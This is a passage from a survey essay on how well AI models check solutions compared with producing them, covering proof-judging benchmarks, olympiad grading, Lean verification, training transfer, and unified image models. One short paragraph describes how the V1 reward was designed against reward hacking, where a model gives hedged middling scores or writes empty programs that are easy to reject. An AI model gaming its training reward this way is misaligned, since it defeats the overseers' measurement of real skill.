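gpt-oss-120b differs from the small models in size, family and training, and Agrawal and colleagues can't say which difference matters. They also didn't measure how often it would get the right answer if it simply solved the original problems itself. It may check well mainly because it works out the answer and looks for a match. In that case, the experiment shows that good solvers make good checkers but reveals little about checking as a separate skill.

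Some evidence suggests that a checker can help just by being a different model from the one that answered. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer questions and measured how improbable each answer was under a second model, without asking the second model to judge it. On MMLU exam questions, the wrong answer was more improbable in 73% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The first model's own uncertainty ranked such pairs correctly only 59% of the time.

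On these questions, the method worked about equally well whether or not the second model was much better at answering them. This suggests that a checker with different blind spots can be useful even if it isn't stronger. On trivia questions, where the first model wrote free-form answers, a stronger second model did help. These results may not carry over to large reasoning models, because none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters and the probability a model assigns to an answer is not the same as a judgment it reaches by reasoning about that answer.

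### Writing proofs and judging them

Most mathematics problems have a final answer that a checker can work out and compare, but a proof has to be checked step by step. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write proofs and how well they check them. The models were given 245 problems to prove, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. They also judged 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians had already labelled as sound or flawed.

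The table shows 7 of the 11 entries. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, an average that falls closer to the lower number. Judging proofs by flipping a coin would score about 50.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Doctoral problems proved | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Combined checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 |
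| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 26.7% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 28.9% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 |

GPT-5.5 was the best at writing proofs and scored highest at judging them. But Claude Opus 4.8, the second-best at undergraduate proofs, judged proofs about as well as gpt-oss-120b, which was by far the worst at writing them. GLM-5.2 proved far fewer undergraduate problems than GPT-5.5 but judged proofs almost as well.

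Kong and colleagues also used a stricter score that required models to give a sound reason for each verdict. On this score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 64.9. GPT-5.5's rejection rate on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Knowing that a proof is flawed doesn't help much in repairing it without knowing where the flaw is.

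### Strict checkers and lenient ones

A checker can fail by accepting a flawed proof or by rejecting a sound one. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b mostly accepted flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5 made both kinds of mistake. In one error analysis, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 sound ones, while Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, accepted 251 flawed proofs and rejected 17 sound ones.

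Nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections came from being too strict. It treated omitted routine steps or unusual notation as serious errors. The mathematicians had separated errors that make a proof fail from slips that an author could easily fix. A checker has to make the same distinction, which depends partly on what mathematicians consider acceptable.

The choice of score affects which kind of checker looks better. GPT-5.2 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the combined score, 65.9 to 54.4, because a low rejection rate sharply lowers the harmonic mean. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100, which corrects for guessing, puts Claude Opus 4.8 slightly ahead, 34 to 32.

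For a more direct comparison, the researchers used 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. They ranked the 11 entries by how many of these problems each proved and by how well each judged 91 proofs of them, using the stricter score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Proving had a correlation of 0.784 with rejecting flawed proofs, but only 0.214 with the combined checking score.

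Better provers also tended to reject more sound proofs. The correlation between proving and accepting sound proofs was −0.492. GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the sound proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99%. Being better at proving may make a model better at spotting errors, but better provers would also reject more flawed proofs if they were just stricter. The average of the rates at which models accepted sound proofs and rejected flawed ones has a correlation of about −0.16 with proving. With only 11 entries, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different effort settings, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

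Kong and colleagues also compared the mistakes GPT-5.5 made with those it overlooked. Structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, accounted for only 2 of its 94 failed proofs but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. The researchers conclude that a model can avoid a type of error in its own proofs without being able to detect it in others. This seems plausible, but they don't report how many structural errors GPT-5.5 caught, so it's unclear whether it was especially bad at finding them.

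These checking scores, including the 65.1, are probably lower than the models would get on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview check each proof several times and kept only those on which it gave conflicting verdicts.

The proving scores are uncertain too, since a model graded the proofs. Kong and colleagues trained a version of Intern-S2-Preview as the grader and passed a proof only if it was accepted in all eight checks. On 94 proofs held out of its training, the grader accepted 79% of the sound ones and rejected 85% of the flawed ones. At those rates, a model that proved 60% of the problems would score about 54%. The grader was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on these proofs, although it was trained from one of the weakest provers, so a good checker doesn't have to start out as a good solver.

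### Grading with and without a solution

Competition judges usually have a reference solution and a marking scheme, which give them much of what they would otherwise have to work out. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these materials help models. They inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

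On the agreement scale used, 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model scored below the 0.70 that some researchers consider acceptable for automated grading in education. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53.

Several models graded too generously even with this help. Kimi K2.5's grades were 2.2 points too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro's were 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.6 points too low. Two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B, did worse with the reference solution than without it, because they often failed to follow it.

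Part of the shortfall came from how the researchers asked for a grade. When a model instead argued for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judged which argument was fairest, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and Qwen3.5 27B's rose from 0.30 to 0.57. All of these figures come from only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

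The study also didn't compare the models' grades with their ability to solve the problems. But the difference between the two conditions suggests that grading a proof is hard partly because the grader has to work out what a correct proof would look like.

Cheaper models can do surprisingly well when they have a solution and only need to decide whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared several models with human graders on 200 olympiad proofs. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 of 7 points, and a grader that failed every proof would have been right 71.5% of the time.

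| Grader | Agreement with people on pass or fail | Cost of grading 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | $7.07 |

The differences are too small to rank the four. In three more runs, gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse, which brought its average down to 85.1%. It still did about as well as models that cost 20 to 100 times as much, even though it was the weakest prover in the tests by Kong and colleagues. A reference solution seems to make up for much of what a weak solver lacks, since the model can compare two arguments instead of finding one itself. Grayzel cites a comparison without reference solutions in which cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the most capable ones.

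The expensive models were still better when the exact grade mattered, because they ranked the proofs more like the human graders did. No grader was reliable enough to certify a proof. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel passed a proof only if three cheap models all approved it, but people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

The newest models in these grading tests date from mid-2026, so current models may grade better. Models have recently improved at proving, but the tests don't show whether they have improved equally at judging proofs without a reference solution.

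### Letting a program check the proof

In mathematics, people can avoid relying on a model's judgment by writing the theorem and its proof as code in Lean, which checks every step. Lean doesn't accept a gap because the style is persuasive or reject a step because the notation is unusual. The result doesn't depend on how well the model that wrote the proof can judge proofs.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe how to combine checking in Lean with ordinary checking by models. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in words, and another looks for errors. If the second copy finds one, it reports where, and the first tries again. Once the second copy accepts the proof, the first translates it into Lean. A person then compares the theorem in the code with the original theorem, and Lean checks the steps.

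The person is necessary because Lean only confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in the code. If a model mistranslates the theorem, it might state it only for numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Someone who sees the proof pass might then believe that the original theorem is true.

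Lean also doesn't check the proof written in words. The model may fix a mistake while translating that proof into Lean, or find a different argument that works. The theorem is then proved, but the written explanation can still be wrong. Le Duc and Liberti accept this, since they only want to know whether the theorem is true. A student who wants feedback on an essay-style proof, or a mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem holds, would still need someone to check the written argument.

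Translating proofs into Lean can also be slow. Le Duc and Liberti initially reported that their method had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, along with many open conjectures. In a later version, they warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet, because the translation was taking much longer than expected. Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until Lean covers far more of research mathematics.

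## Whether training one ability improves the other

In the tests by Kong and colleagues, models that were better at writing proofs also rejected more flawed ones, but the models differed in size, training data and many other ways. Researchers can avoid these differences by training a single model on one ability and measuring how the other changes. If solving and checking draw on the same knowledge, improving one should also improve the other.

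This test isn't perfect. A model can learn something but use it in only one format. For example, models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Training can also teach habits that help with both tasks, such as reasoning before answering, even if the tasks share no knowledge.

### Training a model to agree with itself

In 2023, Li and colleagues tried to train Alpaca-30B, an open model, to stop contradicting itself on six tasks. Its verdicts matched its answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 65% when the model wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks.

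The model answered questions and judged its own answers. The researchers kept only the cases where the answer and the verdict agreed, trained the model on them, and repeated the process, without supplying the right answers. After three rounds, the model's answers and verdicts agreed 94% of the time. Training on all the cases instead left agreement at 63%.

Accuracy improved less evenly:

| Task | Checking, before | Checking, after three rounds | Production, before | Production, after three rounds |
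|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.3% | 82.9% | 66.8% | 72.7% |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 97.0% | 96.3% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Staying in character | 81.7% | 99.6% | 41.8% | 83.7% |
| Trivia | 65.4% | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 75.4% | 85.3% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Answering harmful questions harmlessly | 85.7% | 96.7% | 75.4% | 83.7% |

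On trivia and style, checking improved but production hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that when one ability is much stronger, cases where the two agree mostly reflect that ability, so only the weaker one improves. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. On the equation task, production accuracy rose to 63.1% after one round of training but fell to 47.5% by the third, while consistency rose from 82% to 97% between those rounds.

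In a more extreme example, *RankAlign* trained Gemma 2 2B to rank answers the same way when checking as when writing. On trivia, the correlation between its checking and writing scores rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The share of right answers whose first token was among the model's 100 most likely fell from 89% to 45%. Two Llama models lost little of their ability to produce answers.

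*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* does the reverse, training a model's writing probabilities to follow its verdicts, using some labelled answers. After this training, Gemma 4 31B's writing probabilities, adjusted for how common each text is, ranked correct Python programs above incorrect ones 94% of the time, up from 73%. Training on the labels alone raised this to 85%. The model also got better at checking, but the paper doesn't show that its single most likely answer improved.

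### Training only to solve or only to judge

All these methods tie the two abilities together, so they can't show whether practice at one improves the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two abilities separately in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

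The researchers rewarded one copy of each model only for solving problems, and another copy only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. A program determined which solutions were right by comparing their final answers with a reference. Each training batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers left out problems that the model never solved.

Solving accuracy in this table is an average over six mathematics tests:

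| Model | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to solve problems changed their checking accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training them to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with solutions that were 24%, 41% and 74% shorter.

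Chen and colleagues also alternated between the two kinds of training, which gave solving scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. At every model size, this was better than training only to solve, but at 3B it was no better than training only to judge.

### How one-sided the transfer is

The contrast nearly disappears in the largest model, where training to solve improved checking almost as much as training to judge did. Three models are too few to show whether this is a trend or chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and focused on mathematics.

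The models in the table all checked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A model's own mistakes may become harder to spot as it improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a checker that received no further training made more errors as the solver improved. Because the solutions in the table all came from the same source, harder mistakes can't explain why training to solve improved checking so little. But the scores are raw accuracies, so they could also change because a model became stricter or more lenient.

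Other experiments also suggest that training a model to solve problems does little to improve its ability to check solutions. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. The trained model was only slightly better than the original at checking its own work.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. Training it only to pick the better of two answers raised its judging score from 61.3 to 68.1. Training the original model only to answer questions instead lowered its judging score to 57.2. The two versions were almost equal at answering questions, scoring 56.4 and 56.7. When the researchers then trained the judging version to answer questions, its judging score fell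 from 68.1 to 62.9.

The transfer from judging to solving is harder to assess, because matching the results of training to solve means little if that training didn't help much. Chen and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the untrained models' solving scores, but they do report some for the 1.5B model, based on majority votes over several answers. On MATH-500, it scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Training to solve therefore added only two percentage points on this measure, though majority votes may understate the improvement in single answers.

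The averages also combine tests with differing results. The 7B model trained to judge did better on MATH-500 (74.7% versus 70.9%) but worse on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition (11.7% versus 18.1%). The 2025 AIME is the only one of the six tests newer than the Qwen2.5 models. It has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

### What practice at judging might teach

Chen and colleagues think that models trained to judge catch their own mistakes while solving and so waste fewer steps. To test this, they took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the one trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. This is good evidence that training a model to judge helps it notice errors.

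Another explanation is that practice at judging improves reasoning in general. If a model judges solutions by working out the answers itself, training it to judge also gives it practice at solving problems.

A model's score on solving problems can rise even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of Chen and colleagues' models, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model's training data may have included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly made calculation problems, only correct rewards gave this model steady gains.

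Memorized test problems may not be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2, another open model, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The model's accuracy on real math problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the training prompt still asked it to solve a math problem. The training probably made it easier for the model to use abilities it already had.

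Chen and colleagues did not train a model on random verdicts, so their results can't show how much of the improvement in solving came from learning to judge. Wang and colleagues ran a related control, rewarding their image model only for reasoning before it answered, in the required format. This raised its score on image reasoning from 42.1 to 43.9, while training to judge raised it to 45.8, so about half of the gain came from the format. On tests of perception, the format reward lowered the score from 58.6 to 57.4, but training to judge raised it to 60.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing answers taught the model to look at images more carefully, which would mean that practice at judging taught it more than to reason before answering.

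Wu and Raghunathan tested whether training a model with feedback on its mistakes makes it better at solving problems. They took a model that had stopped improving and trained it further while a checker criticized its attempts. They rewarded only the final solution. The model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the first attempt, before any feedback, while more of the original training gave no improvement. Most of the gain remained when the model criticized its own work instead of using a specially trained checker. The researchers think the model learned more general reasoning skills, though it was practicing how to correct solutions and was not rewarded for its judgments of them.

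They also found that rewarding a checker only for correct verdicts, as Chen and colleagues did, barely made its feedback more useful. A checker can learn to recognize that a solution is wrong without learning to locate the flaw. A better method used a second copy of the checker, which was given a reference solution. The first copy wrote feedback without the reference, and training moved its token probabilities toward those of the second copy. Training the first copy on feedback written by the second instead brought no gain.

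A checker may also learn to spot particular kinds of error. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a trained checker rejected 91% of wrong programs with familiar kinds of error, but only 74% of wrong programs that other systems had written while trying to fix real bugs. It still rejected most of the second group, so what it had learned partly carried over to unfamiliar errors.

### Comparing answers in pairs

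Chen and colleagues had their models judge one solution at a time. A model that judges this way has no other solution for comparison and may give nearly everything a high score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for a problem and scored each from 1 to 10. It gave 12 of them a 10, although only four were right, and the program it finally chose was too slow to pass.

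Singh and colleagues instead show the model two answers together and have it score both. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one:

weight of a comparison = max(difference between the two scores / 9, τ)

Here τ is a small minimum weight, and an answer's rating is its weighted share of wins. Suppose an answer beats one rival 9 to 3 and loses to another 5 to 6. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its rating is 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons.

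Comparing all 16 answers with one another would take 120 comparisons. The researchers use 16 to 48, and after some initial rounds they mostly pair answers with similar ratings, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This improved the final choice on most tests:

| Model and test | Scoring one answer at a time | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, competition programming (CodeContests) | 66.1% | 73.3% |
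| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, competition programming (CodeContests) | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, faults in real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 28.3% | 33.3% |

Comparing pairs of answers uses more computation than scoring each answer separately, but it did better even when both methods had the same budget. With 64 calls to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy on programming problems was about 45% with pairs and 33% with single scores. Some of the apparent weakness of self-checking therefore comes from asking for one score at a time. Models trained only to solve problems might also look like better checkers if they could compare answers, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. A comparison always produces a winner, even when every answer is wrong, so it can't replace judging whether an answer is right.

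Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct jointly to write programs and to compare them. Their reward had to prevent two ways of cheating. The model could give every program a middling score to avoid large errors, so they rewarded only scores close to the true one. It could also write empty programs, which are easy to reject, so every pair had to include at least one program that worked.

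For each problem, this model made four attempts at solving and four at comparing, while a model trained only to solve made eight solving attempts. The model trained on both still solved more problems on its first try, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points on CodeContests. On CodeContests, it also did about 6 points better than a model trained to solve problems and score single programs.

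## Image models that describe better than they draw

A language model both solves problems and checks solutions in text. Some newer models can also reply with pictures, so researchers can test whether a fact that a model can state also appears in its drawings.

### How one system reads and makes images

A unified multimodal model both answers questions about images and makes images. Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt.

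*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine image generation with a language model. In BLIP3-o and UniWorld, the language model processes the request and passes its activations to a diffusion generator. Chameleon turns images into tokens, like those used for text, and uses one network to predict both image and text tokens. Bagel predicts text token by token and generates images by diffusion, with different components for each.

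*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing one system on both drawing and judging compares the two abilities more directly than using a separate system for each, as West and colleagues did in 2023. But the parts of one system that draw and judge may still share little, since many unified models use one image encoder for answering questions and another for drawing.

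### The same question in words and pictures

GapEval, the benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues, has 646 questions that a model can answer either way. They fall into four categories:

- World knowledge, such as naming or drawing the animal that researchers commonly use to study cancer because it is genetically similar to humans (a mouse).
- Numerical perception, such as looking at three ducks and two birds, swapping the numbers, and describing or drawing the result.
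- Instruction following, such as describing or drawing a kitchen scene without its fruit knife.
- Reasoning, such as working out what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over one end.

Each model answered every question ten times in each form. GPT-5 mini graded the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage right in words, then in pictures, for 5 of the 11 unified models:

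| Model | World knowledge | Numerical perception | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 73.0 / 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 | 19.0 / 1.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 61.3 / 30.5 |
| Bagel | 88.2 / 58.5 | 17.0 / 8.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 5.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 / 35.5 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 9.6 / 55.6 | 17.2 / 4.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 / 92.7 | 10.6 / 3.6 | 62.1 / 46.6 | 36.8 / 1.4 |

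All 11 models did better in words than in pictures on world knowledge and reasoning. A question counts as a success only if the model answers it correctly both in words and with a picture. GPT-Image-1 succeeded on 66.7% of the world knowledge questions, and it could answer in words nearly every question that it answered correctly with a picture. Almost all its failures were on questions it answered correctly only in words, as one would expect of a model that has the facts but can't always draw them.

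Three models, including Bagel and OmniGen2, followed instructions better in pictures than in words. Removing a knife from a photograph is ordinary image editing, but describing a picture that doesn't exist yet is an unusual request. One wrong answer described the original scene, with the knife still in it.

The world knowledge questions compare two ways of expressing the same fact. They don't compare recognition with production, because naming a mouse is also production.

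The data have some flaws. According to one caption, GPT-5 mini produced the GPT answers in words, so the GPT-Image-1 row may combine two systems. UniPic2 is listed as getting 7.9% of the reasoning questions right in both words and pictures but only 3.9% right in pictures, which is impossible.

### What the gap score measures

Wang, Chen and colleagues summarize the difference with a gap score from 0 to 100. They base it on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of a test together. Each model has an ability θ in words and another in pictures, and each form has a difficulty β:

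*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If Δ is the difference between a model's two abilities, its initial gap is

|Δ| / (1 + |Δ|)

The researchers then adjust the gap for how often the model gets both forms right or both wrong:

log odds of final gap = log odds of initial gap + 2 × share both wrong − 2 × share both right

A model can get a higher gap score just because it fails more often. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time in words and 60% in pictures, and another is right 20% and 4% of the time. If both forms are equally difficult, each model's odds of a right answer are six times as high in words, so both have an initial gap of 64. But if the first model gets 55% of the questions right in both forms and the second gets only 3%, their final scores are about 40 and 89. In the real data, OneCAT had a gap score of 62 on numerical perception, even though it scored 9.0% in words and 9.8%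 in pictures.

A good model can also have a wide gap if one of its abilities is much stronger than the other. Bagel beat OneCAT on instruction following both in words (59% to 50%) and in pictures (76% to 41%). But its gap score was also higher, 57 to 38, because its two results were further apart.

The formulas also don't set a zero point. Adding the same amount to every model's ability in words and to the difficulty of answering in words changes every gap score but none of the predicted results. The percentages are therefore easier to interpret than the gap scores.

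### Facts taught through one side

Wang, Chen and colleagues also taught three models new facts. In one experiment, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of familiar objects, such as a microwave and a rice cooker. They trained a model either to label a picture of a microwave "rice cooker" or to draw a microwave when asked for a rice cooker. If the model stored the name in one place, either kind of training should have changed both its labels and its drawings.

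Training the models to use the new names greatly improved their naming, to 0.62 for Bagel and 0.56 for OmniGen2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly changed what they drew. Training Show-o to draw the swapped objects raised its drawing score to 0.89 and left its naming almost unchanged. The researchers also taught the models about 100 obscure objects that none of them had been able to name or draw, and a little of what the models learned in one task carried over to the other.

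Naming was also faster to learn than drawing. Show-o reached about 0.8 on naming within a few thousand training steps, but took much longer to approach that level on drawing.

The direction of training may explain part of this gap. A model that learns to name pictures has not practiced producing pictures from names. Language models have a similar problem with text alone, as Calderon and colleagues found when they asked about facts in reverse. The image-model result is good evidence that these models don't automatically share what they learn between describing and drawing, but it doesn't show that the difference between words and pictures is the cause.

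### Newer models on Unison

Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *Unison*, compared the two abilities on 13 open models and two newer commercial ones. Their benchmark has 2,169 items in four parts. In the part on internal consistency, a model answers questions about a picture that matches a caption, such as how many people are in it. It then draws the caption, and a separate model answers the same questions about the drawing. The last column gives the share of questions for which both answers were right:

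| Model | Answers about the picture | Answers from its drawing | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| BAGEL | 96.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 92.3% | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| TokenFlow | 93.0% | 47.1% | 44.5% |
| D-DiT | 86.5% | 65.0% | 58.1% |

All 15 models described better than they drew. The gap was about 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 12 for GPT-5.2, much smaller than for most of the open models.

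Liu and colleagues suggest that D-DiT is more consistent than TokenFlow because it uses diffusion for both text and images, while TokenFlow keeps the two abilities more separate. But D-DiT's combined score is higher mainly because it draws better. When TokenFlow drew correctly, it also answered correctly about the original picture 94% of the time, compared with 89% for D-DiT.

Another part of Unison shows the opposite pattern. The models had to draw an intermediate picture, such as a cube folded from a flat pattern, and then use it to answer a question with four options. GPT-5.2 scored 58.2% for its drawings and 44.8% for its answers. A model can apparently draw a helpful picture and still answer the question incorrectly.

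### Whether drawing is simply harder

A model can answer a question about cancer research by writing "a mouse", but to draw the mouse it has to get the ears, tail and proportions right, and a grader may reject the picture for an error that has nothing to do with cancer research. People who attribute such gaps to the test would therefore expect lower scores for drawing even if the model's knowledge were the same.

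Some of the GapEval results support this objection. In the published example about the U-shaped tube, the text question is what happens to the water, but the drawing prompt already includes the answer, that it rises on the right, so failing to draw this is not a failure of reasoning. If many of the prompts are like this, Bagel's 5.4% for reasoning in pictures mostly measures its ability to draw diagrams.

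The most detailed evidence on drawing errors comes from Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They used software to list more than 31,000 facts about 2,000 photographs, covering the objects, their attributes and how they relate to one another. The models answered questions about each photograph and also drew the scene from a written description. The last two columns of this table cover only relations between objects that the researchers could match to objects in the drawing:

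| Model | Answers, all facts | Drawing, all facts | Answers, matched relations | Drawing, matched relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.912 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.681 | 0.499 | 0.745 | 0.908 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.659 | 0.499 | 0.695 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5 with GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.684 | 0.804 | 0.662 | 0.917 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.906 |

Most of the open models were better overall at answering than at drawing, mainly because their drawings left out objects or made them unrecognizable to the software. Each scene had about eight to ten objects, and a drawing that left one out lost every fact about it. For the objects that appeared, the models' drawings were more accurate than their answers.

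The two commercial systems drew better than they answered questions, even when all the facts counted. But the tasks weren't equally hard, because the description gave the models the facts to draw, while they had to find those facts in a crowded photograph to answer the questions.

Difficulty with rendering can't explain all of these gaps. Show-o learned to draw the swapped objects but not to name them, even though naming them took only a few words. OmniGen2 scored 35.5% for its world knowledge pictures, while FLUX.1-dev, the image generator that Wang, Chen and colleagues say it is built on, scored 57.1% on its own. OmniGen2 could answer 86.2% of the same questions in words, so it probably lost much of its drawing ability when its developers combined its language and image parts or trained them together.

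### Using a generator to recognize images

Researchers can avoid the demands of drawing by measuring how well an existing picture fits what a generator has learned. Two 2023 papers, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, showed how to do this without further training. The researcher adds noise to a picture and has the generator predict the noise once for each possible caption. The chosen caption is the one with the smallest average error:

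chosen caption = the *c* that minimizes the average of ‖actual noise − noise predicted with caption *c*‖²

If the picture shows a dog, the caption "a dog" should help the generator predict the noise better than "a cat" does. The method resembles comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences.

Jeong and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on 33 tasks. The generators often did better than CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, at judging where objects were, but they were poor at counting. The newest version drew complex scenes best, but in one comparison its accuracy was 39%, while earlier versions reached 43%.

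Each generator did well on its own pictures and worse on pictures from the other versions, and the drop was largest for the newest generator. Adjusting the weight given to each noise level, using 5% of the test data, recovered much of what the newest version lost on real photographs. Some of its apparent weakness therefore came from how the researchers read out its judgments.

The good results on a generator's own pictures are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the researchers kept only the pictures that people judged correct. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that left 6 of 400 pictures of objects in a specified position. A picture may also fit its original caption unusually well because the generator used that caption to make it.

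In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) instead trained an image generator to give its answers as pictures. They started with Google's Nano Banana Pro and mixed a small amount of vision data into its usual training. A user can ask the resulting model, Vision Banana, to color every skateboard yellow, and software reads the answer from the yellow pixels. On a test of labelling street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 and SAM 3, a specialist model, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on that dataset. Vision Banana was also slightly better than the best specialist model at estimating distances, and people liked its ordinary pictures about as much as the original model's.

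Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had most of this knowledge and only needed to learn how to express it. That is plausible because they changed the training mix so little, but the added data included labelled examples of these tasks, so the model may have learned part of the skill from those examples.

### Possible and impossible motion

Video generators often make objects pass through each other or fall strangely. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can still distinguish possible motion from impossible motion. They made pairs of simulated clips that looked alike except that one broke a physical law, for instance by showing a ball bounce too high. They counted an error when a model predicted the noise added to the impossible clip at least as well as the noise added to the possible one.

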